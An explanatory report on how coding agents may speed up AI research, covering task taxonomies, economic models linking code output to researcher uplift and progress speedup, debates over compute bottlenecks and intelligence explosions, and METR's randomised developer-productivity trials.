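# Coding agents and the acceleration of AI development: the evidence and what to monitor

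## How AI models are developed and where coding agents take part

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects computer code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models use coding agents to help build the next ones, so better agents may speed up the development of even better ones. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*). Researchers can now investigate part of this idea by measuring how much faster, if at all, AI improves with AI's help.

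AI research and development means all the work of improving AI models, from choosing ideas to building, running and analysing experiments. Definitions differ slightly in scope. Toner and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes the design of better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes research on safety and security.

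A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In pre-training, the network predicts the next word in enormous quantities of text, and a program adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers make the model more useful by training it on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The finished model then runs on large groups of chips to answer users' requests. Companies need processing power, known as compute, for every stage and for their experiments.

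The large training run is the best-known part of AI development, but much labour also goes into finding improvements to include in it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps an improvement has to go through. Researchers design it, write evaluations (tests of the model's performance), write the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

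### Six phases of the work

The most detailed public list of these tasks is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. Economists use it to study automation, but its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to help much here. Epoch's list has more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

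Suppose a team suspects that its model would repair software better after training on a new kind of exercise. In the *decide* phase, a research lead chooses whether to run this experiment next, ahead of others that need the same chips. In *design*, a researcher plans to train two copies of a small model, one with the exercises and one without, and compare them on a fixed set of bugs. In *build*, the team writes the code that generates the exercises and marks the answers. In *run*, engineers start the training and monitor it so they can restore the run if a machine fails or the error rate suddenly climbs. In *analyse*, the team tries to work out why the copy trained on the exercises scored higher. It may have learned to repair software, or some of the test bugs may have leaked into the exercises. In *communicate*, the researcher writes a memo with the main results. The lead then returns to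 the *decide* phase and chooses whether the method deserves a large amount of compute and a place in the main model.

Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but rejected the idea because tasks like writing experiment code would appear in every stage and because real training doesn't divide neatly into pre-training and post-training. Other writers use a coarser division between research, which covers deciding and designing, and engineering, which covers building and running. Analysis belongs partly to each, since plotting results is routine but Toner and colleagues class interpreting unexpected results as a scientist's job.

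Epoch also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it assists while a person mostly leads. At 3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. These ratings are judgements, and Epoch presents the list as a first attempt based on reading and brainstorming. The list treats large and small tasks alike, so the number of automated tasks does not measure how much of the work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Epoch also acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress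 in ways that look nothing like present human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

### What a coding agent does in a working session

A session with a coding agent usually starts with a request in ordinary language. The agent is a language model with tools to search and edit files, run commands and read the output. It looks through the existing code, writes a change, runs it and uses any error messages to revise it, until the tests pass or it needs a person's help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster, and let it choose how to investigate. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, reproduced the failure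 and confirmed a fix.

Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand until about 2023, then began asking chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. The company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and agents began to write and edit whole files. The decisive change was that the model could run the code it wrote. A person has to paste any error message back into a chatbot that only suggests code, so the work moves only as fast as the person can attend to it. By 2026 agents were also delegating hours of work to other agents. OpenAI now tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including the "subagents" that the first agents start.

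Coding agents can also work outside the build phase, for example by monitoring a training run overnight, plotting the results, drafting the memo or proposing the next experiment. AI models also contribute to AI development without acting as agents. Toner and colleagues describe how companies use them at massive scale to filter training data and grade other models' answers.

### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

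Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the process that builds their successors, which then improve it further. The term causes confusion because its usage varies. Anthropic reserves it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says it has not reached that point. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, also acknowledge a weaker form in which people remain involved. A company can therefore say without contradiction that AI is helping to build its next model and that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

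Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing over the execution of the work, the review of it, and the decisions about what to do and what to approve. If an engineer asks an agent to speed up a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip), the agent may do all of the execution, but a person chose the kernel and judges whether the faster version is fit to use. This is partial automation under human direction. A system that built its successor alone would also have to pick the research questions, allocate the compute, judge which results to trust and authorise the final training run. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, makes a similar distinction in its own scale of autonomy, in which AI identifies the research objectives itself only at the highest level.

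Full automation and fast progress can each happen without the other. People with very good tools might advance quickly while still making every important decision. Conversely, Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research, but each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.

### Why coding came first

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers and found that they expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than generating ideas. Toner and colleagues arrange the work in four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and finally strategy and leadership at the top.

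Much of the reason is that a computer can check code. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model a bug report and the code from a real project, and counts the model's fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The same kind of check works in training, because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt and experts would be too slow to score millions of them. Examples of code are plentiful too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded roughly one billion code changes in 2025, according to Anthropic. AI developers also know programming first-hand, so they are well placed to notice where a model fails at it and to build training exercises in response.

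Code also matters to AI companies because every other phase of development depends on it. Research teams need code to clean data, run experiments, evaluate them and plot the results. An agent that codes well is therefore useful to a research team even if it contributes no research ideas.

The features that made coding easy to automate also make it a doubtful guide to how easily the rest of AI development can be automated. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if its goal is vague, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or its success is hard to measure. Choosing a research direction is messy in nearly all these ways. No test suite exists for it, and the team may not learn whether it chose well until months later, after it has used the compute. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected automation to keep advancing to more demanding tasks, with each advance speeding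 up the next. Others suspected that the tasks AI is now taking over differ in kind from those that remain, so fast progress on coding only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Showing that coding agents speed up AI development requires evidence on three linked quantities. The *coding speedup* is how many times faster a person produces code per hour with AI than without it. *Researcher uplift* is how many times more useful research a person produces with AI than without it, across all their tasks. The *progress speedup* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI assistance, given the compute available. People often cite a fourth number instead, the *code output multiple*, which is how many times more code a person produces than before AI tools, regardless of hours spent. It can rise simply because agents take on low-priority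 clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done.

A large coding speedup can produce only a small progress speedup. If a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them on code, a coding speedup of 5 cuts those 12 hours to 2.4. The same week's work then takes 30.4 hours, so researcher uplift is 40 divided by 30.4, or about 1.3. If a typical project takes ten weeks, four of human work and six of waiting for training runs, that uplift cuts the human work to about three weeks and the whole project to about nine, a progress speedup of only about 1.1. Starting a second project during the wait would help only if the company had spare chips.

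| Change in the imagined team | Researcher uplift | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 5 times faster | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Coding 5 times faster, all other human tasks twice as fast | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a pattern known as Amdahl's law. In the example, agents that help moderately with everything speed up progress more than agents that make coding instantaneous. The example does not include the time agents could save by making training runs faster. If agents rewrote the training programs so that the runs took three weeks instead of six, the progress speedup in the first row would rise from 1.1 to about 1.7 with no change in researcher uplift.

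Estimates differ on how much faster researchers must work to produce a given speedup in AI progress at real companies. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's figures for its Mythos model, Redwood Research guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if researchers' labour became about five times faster. Anthropic's estimate of the labour speedup required is several times higher.

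Each kind of evidence covers only part of the chain from coding speedup to researcher uplift to progress speedup. Randomised experiments measure the coding speedup by randomly assigning developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tests of engineering capability bear on the coding speedup that agents could deliver, while tests of experiment design and research judgement bear on researcher uplift because they cover the rest of a researcher's work. Surveys ask researchers to estimate their own uplift. Usage records, such as those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, indicate how much of the work agents do, which helps relate coding speedup to researcher uplift. Economic models calculate the progress speedup expected from a given researcher uplift and amount of compute. Trends in model capability bear directly on the progress speedup,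 although a steeper trend could equally come from more compute or a good human idea.

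## How faster coding could turn into faster AI progress

If researchers spend half their time on code and do everything else at the old pace, even instant coding would only double their output, by Amdahl's law. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), an economic study of successive generations of AI coding tools, describes a similar pattern, in which large gains on individual tasks lead to smaller gains in finished products.

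But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, a team may use more of it in each project, for instance by testing three variants of an idea instead of one. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers finished at most twice as many projects, with the usual amount of code in each, they would write at most twice as much code. So either they now use more code in each project, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones, or both.

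### From code output to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked out what the figure of 8 would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas production function, the formula economists most often use for output that needs more than one input. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher produces, such as plans, analyses and decisions:

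research output = code^s × non-code^(1 − s)

The exponent s is the share of working time that went on code before AI. If AI multiplies code output by M and leaves the rest unchanged, researcher uplift U is simply:

U = M^s

With M = 8 and s = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This exceeds Amdahl's limit of 2 because, in the formula, extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else, with diminishing returns. The formula also leaves out any help AI gives with other tasks. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times faster, uplift would rise to 3.22.

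How well code can make up for other work is an open question. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one severely limits the value of the other. The Cobb-Douglas production function is the case where σ is exactly 1.

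For other values, Kwa uses a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. If g is the coding speedup, then:

U = [s × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 this turns into Amdahl's law. Outsiders don't know g, only the code output multiple M, and the two differ because researchers move time into or out of coding as it gets faster. If they divide their time in the most productive way, the link is:

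M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

For any assumed σ, the two equations give the coding speedup and the uplift. At σ = 0.5, eight times the output means researchers code 23 times faster but have cut coding to 17% of their time, because their other work is now the bottleneck. At σ = 2, they code only 4.8 times faster but spend 83% of their time on it. Despite these differences, uplift is similar, at 2.75 for σ = 0.5 and 2.91 for σ = 2.

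This is because two effects cancel. With a higher elasticity, researchers put more hours into coding, so a smaller coding speedup is enough to explain the same output, which lowers the estimated uplift. But a higher elasticity also makes the extra code more valuable, which raises the estimate. Near σ = 1, the reduction is proportional to ln M, the natural logarithm of the code output multiple, and the increase is proportional to (ln M)²/2. They are equal when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

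The estimate is much more sensitive to s. Kwa chose 0.5, with substantial uncertainty, because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. For a researcher who used to code 12 hours out of 40, s is 0.3 and the eightfold output gives an uplift of only 1.9, compared with 4.3 when s is 0.7. Good records of how researchers spent their time before coding agents arrived would narrow the estimate more than refining the elasticity would.

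### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. To account for this, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of AI research and development equals researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and making it twice as fast takes an uplift of about 3.5.

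Greenblatt's earlier figure of about 5 for a doubling uses the same exponents but refers to AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt estimates that only about two-thirds of this progress comes from better algorithms and the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not enlarge. Doubling the pace of overall progress therefore requires research to go 2.5 times faster, which takes an uplift of 5.3. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress only about 1.5 times faster. Greenblatt reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring an uplift of about 8 for a doubling.

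Much depends on the exponents. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute taking the remainder, and the results then look like this:

| Labour exponent | Research speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles research speed | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 | 21 |

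Two outside estimates lend some support to the bottom row. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme maybe five times faster, which implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute and leaves 0.3 for labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the compute exponent at about 0.67, reasoning that compute takes about that share of research spending and that companies presumably buy inputs in proportion to their usefulness. Both estimates are weak evidence, because the Gemini researcher was speaking loosely and may have had larger training runs in mind as well as experiments, and a company in a hurry may not divide its budget well. Still, they suggest that 1.77 is closer to the middle or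 top of a range than to a cautious estimate.

Anthropic's estimate implies that extra labour speeds up progress less than any row of the table assumes. The company wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff reported an uplift of about 4 at the time, so the required uplift would be about 40. Under Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts Anthropic's estimate and has asked the company to publish its model or let a third party review it.

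### When code output reaches 45 times

Kwa's estimate is stable only near a multiple of 7.4, where the equations happen to give similar answers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a multiple of over 45 for the third quarter, and at that level the same equations give widely different answers. The right half of this table is this report's own calculation, with s still at 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup at M = 8 | Uplift at M = 8 | Coding speedup at M = 45 | Uplift at M = 45 |
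|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.8 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 12.2 |

With Greenblatt's exponents, those uplifts correspond to research going 2 to 4 times faster. When the elasticity σ is near 1, the estimate is about forty times as sensitive to σ as it was at an output multiple of 8.

Data on how researchers spend their time would help distinguish these cases. They would spend only 4% of their hours on code at σ = 0.5, and 96% at σ = 2. Kwa reasoned similarly about the earlier figure, ruling out elasticities below 0.5 after judging that coding was less than 23 times faster and took up more than 17% of people's time. If coding is still less than 23 times faster, a multiple of 45 requires an elasticity of at least 2 and a staff that does almost nothing but code, which seems implausible for a research company. More likely, lines of code written now are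 not comparable to those written in 2024.

### How much of the new code counts

Even if output has risen to 8 times as many lines of code, the lines may not be equivalent, partly because AI-written code tends to be longer. In METR's randomised experiment of early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which reduces the output increase from 8 times to 4.4 times and the uplift to about 2.

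The timing of the increase counts against wordiness as the main explanation. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain that later rise, AI code would have had to get about three times as long for the same function within six months. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier, but Kwa allows that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat.

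Barely useful code is harder to discount, because it does something new. Staff at METR have used agents to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nobody would have written these by hand. Kwa reasons that they can't be worthless, since people choose to make them. If an agent speeds up such a job by less than 25 times and a researcher still finds it worth doing, then an hour of the equivalent handwritten work must be worth at least 4% of an hour of ordinary coding. That minimum is so low that most of the extra lines could still contribute almost nothing.

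The formula partly accounts for this effect, because it gives each additional line less value than the one before. But it also assumes researchers allocate their time to get the most research done. Coding with agents is convenient and often fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs. Kwa suspects this distortion grows with uplift, which would make it worse at 45 times than at 8.

According to the essay *Coding agents accelerate some software tasks more than others*, agents help less with critical infrastructure than with ordinary backend programming, and less still with research, where much of the time is spent forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Kwa's extended model divides code into low-stakes work, such as a throwaway script, and high-stakes work, where errors have serious consequences. It assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup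 on low-stakes code, and that neither kind substitutes well for the other. If the two used to take equal time, the eightfold output implies that low-stakes code is now written 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.49. Over the range of time splits that seem reasonable, Kwa gets an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

Unequal speedups alone, then, do not bring uplift below 2, but several discounts together could. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code may be 1.5 times wordier and that about half of it may have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, which the Cobb-Douglas model converts to an uplift of about 1.6. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess, made in response to Anthropic's figures for Mythos and without using line counts, was 1.55. Kwa's central estimate after all the caveats is 2.5. The gap between these two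 estimates matters less than it might appear, because Greenblatt's main exponents convert them into research speedups of between 1.3 and 1.7.

### When progress would feed on itself

A company could work 1.5 times faster than before and stay at that pace indefinitely. For a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner, with no help from extra chips or staff. The usual starting point is a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of each chip, and R for research effort. Then:

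rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery, and less than 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. It is below 1 if each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, as it usually has in industries from farming to semiconductors.

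These exponents combine into the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This quantity is central to a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on whether automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so effort rises in step with efficiency. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, so successive efficiency doublings get faster. With r = 2 and no duplicated work, if efficiency takes 12 months to double, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months. With r = 0.5, AI still improves itself, but the same three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

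Historical estimates of r, compiled in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, and an estimate from computer chess was 0.83. Ho and Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, with wide error bars. They measured research input by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision work behind a standard component of language models. They suspect that a fuller count of research inputs would raise the estimates. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

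### Whether compute would stop the loop

These estimates assume that research needs only researchers. If it also needs experiments, and the number of chips is fixed, only the labour input grows. Under Cobb-Douglas, the loop then sustains itself when r multiplied by the labour exponent exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models is 1.89. Multiplying it by an exponent of one-third gives about 0.6, well below the threshold, while Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives 1.04, just above it. The exponent that determines how much today's uplift speeds up progress therefore also determines whether a fully automated loop could run away.

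Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a stronger objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that research labour and the compute used for experiments are probably complements, with an elasticity below 1 (Kwa's elasticity is between code and other work). In that case, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the speed of progress, however many brilliant AI researchers a company runs. Lacking an estimate from AI research, they use one of 0.7 from American manufacturing and conclude that a software-driven acceleration would run out of momentum before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also point out that decades of better programming tools have already automated much of the labour in research without an explosion of discoveries.

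In a reply published by Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that if labour and compute start with equal weight, an elasticity of about 0.7 means AI software could never improve more than about 6 times faster than now. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Davidson finds any ceiling under 10 implausible, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every program the company runs. The manufacturing data also come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Those data measure the effect of adding more workers, not the effect of making them smarter or faster.

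Davidson's most direct argument against the premise is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips does not. Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the scale of the largest models count, and that better algorithms do not reduce the share of a company's compute these use. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without any obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. Davidson concludes that compute would probably not limit progress until efficiency had improved by several orders of magnitude, and puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10–40%.

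Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, that would suggest compute and researchers are substitutes. The straightforward version of this test gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. They then allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which makes each near-frontier experiment more expensive, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their model, a loop with an elasticity below 1 runs away only if φ is above 1. Human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion, which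 they consider fairly implausible.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, but testing the second version requires measuring that number. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the smaller ones hold them back.

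Even unlimited compute would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that find the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Some experiments must also wait for earlier ones to finish. If coordination methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or automation raises the rate of growth once without making it accelerate. Nobody has good estimates of which outcome is likely.

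### How close the present loop is

Most of these models begin with AI that can do all of the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that. Greater capability lets AI take on a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already handle. In this model, an explosion requires both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers is spread over more and more tasks.

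Tadepalli estimates the returns to AI efficiency and to capability as ratios of growth rates. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, so the returns to efficiency are 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The returns to capability are 3.45, though their interval also extends below 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli points out that this is not a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published estimates. The model also leaves out experiment compute, and including it could only make the conditions harder to meet. The model's most useful result may be that measuring the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all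 the other inputs together.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and multiply the strengths of three links: from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, from efficiency to the index, and from the index back to research effort. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

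For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Claude Code in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic staff became 4 times more productive over that span, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Kwa's figure of 2.83 times would make it less than 7%. Research effort rose by even less, because labour is only part of it. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself over this period. But 9% is an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the most recent models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

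Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process that are easiest to check until little improvement is left. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress then depends on the parts that AI has not yet learned to improve.

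## Randomised experiments on developer speed

Randomised experiments measure the coding speedup more directly than Kwa's calculation, which infers it from lines of code. Randomising AI use matters because developers who could choose when to use AI would use it on the jobs that suit it best, and a simple comparison would then exaggerate its effect. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies and write that they increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing frontier AI.

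Early experiments found gains in productivity. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) pools three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, access to the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. But this number can also rise if developers split their work into smaller tasks. Other experiments timed everyone on the same small exercise, such as writing a basic web server. Such exercises are unlike most professional work and probably resemble a lot of the code that models learn from.

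### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment by METR, which paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, longer code or smaller tasks could not be mistaken for higher productivity.

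The trial ran from February to June 2025. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for difficulty using the developers' forecasts. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder.

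The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they misjudged the effect of AI. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but the actual figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by about half. Some said that coding with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker.

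The trial gives good reason to distrust self-reported speedups that nobody has checked against measured times. The size of the error may depend on the tools and the work, so it would be a mistake to divide every self-reported speedup by 1.5. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, citing the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

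Becker and Rush's team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. Developers were too optimistic about when AI would help. They already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how they worked. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. There was too little data to estimate how much each factor contributed. The team noted that their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to help even in the setting they studied.

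### The follow-up and what it missed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. It had 57 participants, including 10 from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results and explained why they did not trust them.

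| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent coding speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, and the interval for the returning developers slightly overlaps the original one. METR (2026) still thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, and that the new estimates were probably too low.

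The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Anyone who joined the trial had to do about half of their tasks without it, and a growing share of developers refused. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI, so their absence biases the measured speedup downwards. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

Developers who did take part could still withhold the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, and 30% to 50% of them told METR that they had done so. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them by 10% and makes the other two five times faster. Using AI on all ten would reduce the total from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is 10%. Randomisation can't correct this because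 it only applies to submitted tasks.

A similar bias arises after random assignment if developers abandon tasks they have to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. If the abandoned tasks are the slowest ones, work without AI looks faster than it is, and the benefit of AI looks smaller.

It is also unclear how long a task takes when a developer runs several agents at once. Say a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated while the agent runs for 40 minutes. If the developer reports 50 minutes, the trial understates the speedup. Reporting ten minutes is closer to the labour involved, but it relies on memory and ignores the time lost switching between jobs, so it could overstate the speedup. The direction of the overall error depends on how developers record their time.

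Differences in quality could also bias the measured speedup in either direction. Extra tests and documentation make AI-assisted work take longer, but their benefit isn't counted, while careless code makes the speedup look too large. Some developers told METR that they chose different tasks once they had agents. If the new tasks are less valuable, the speedup overstates the gain.

METR judged that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. The selection seemed to affect a minority of people and tasks, which limits the bias. But that minority includes the most active AI users, who are the open-source developers most similar to staff at an AI company.

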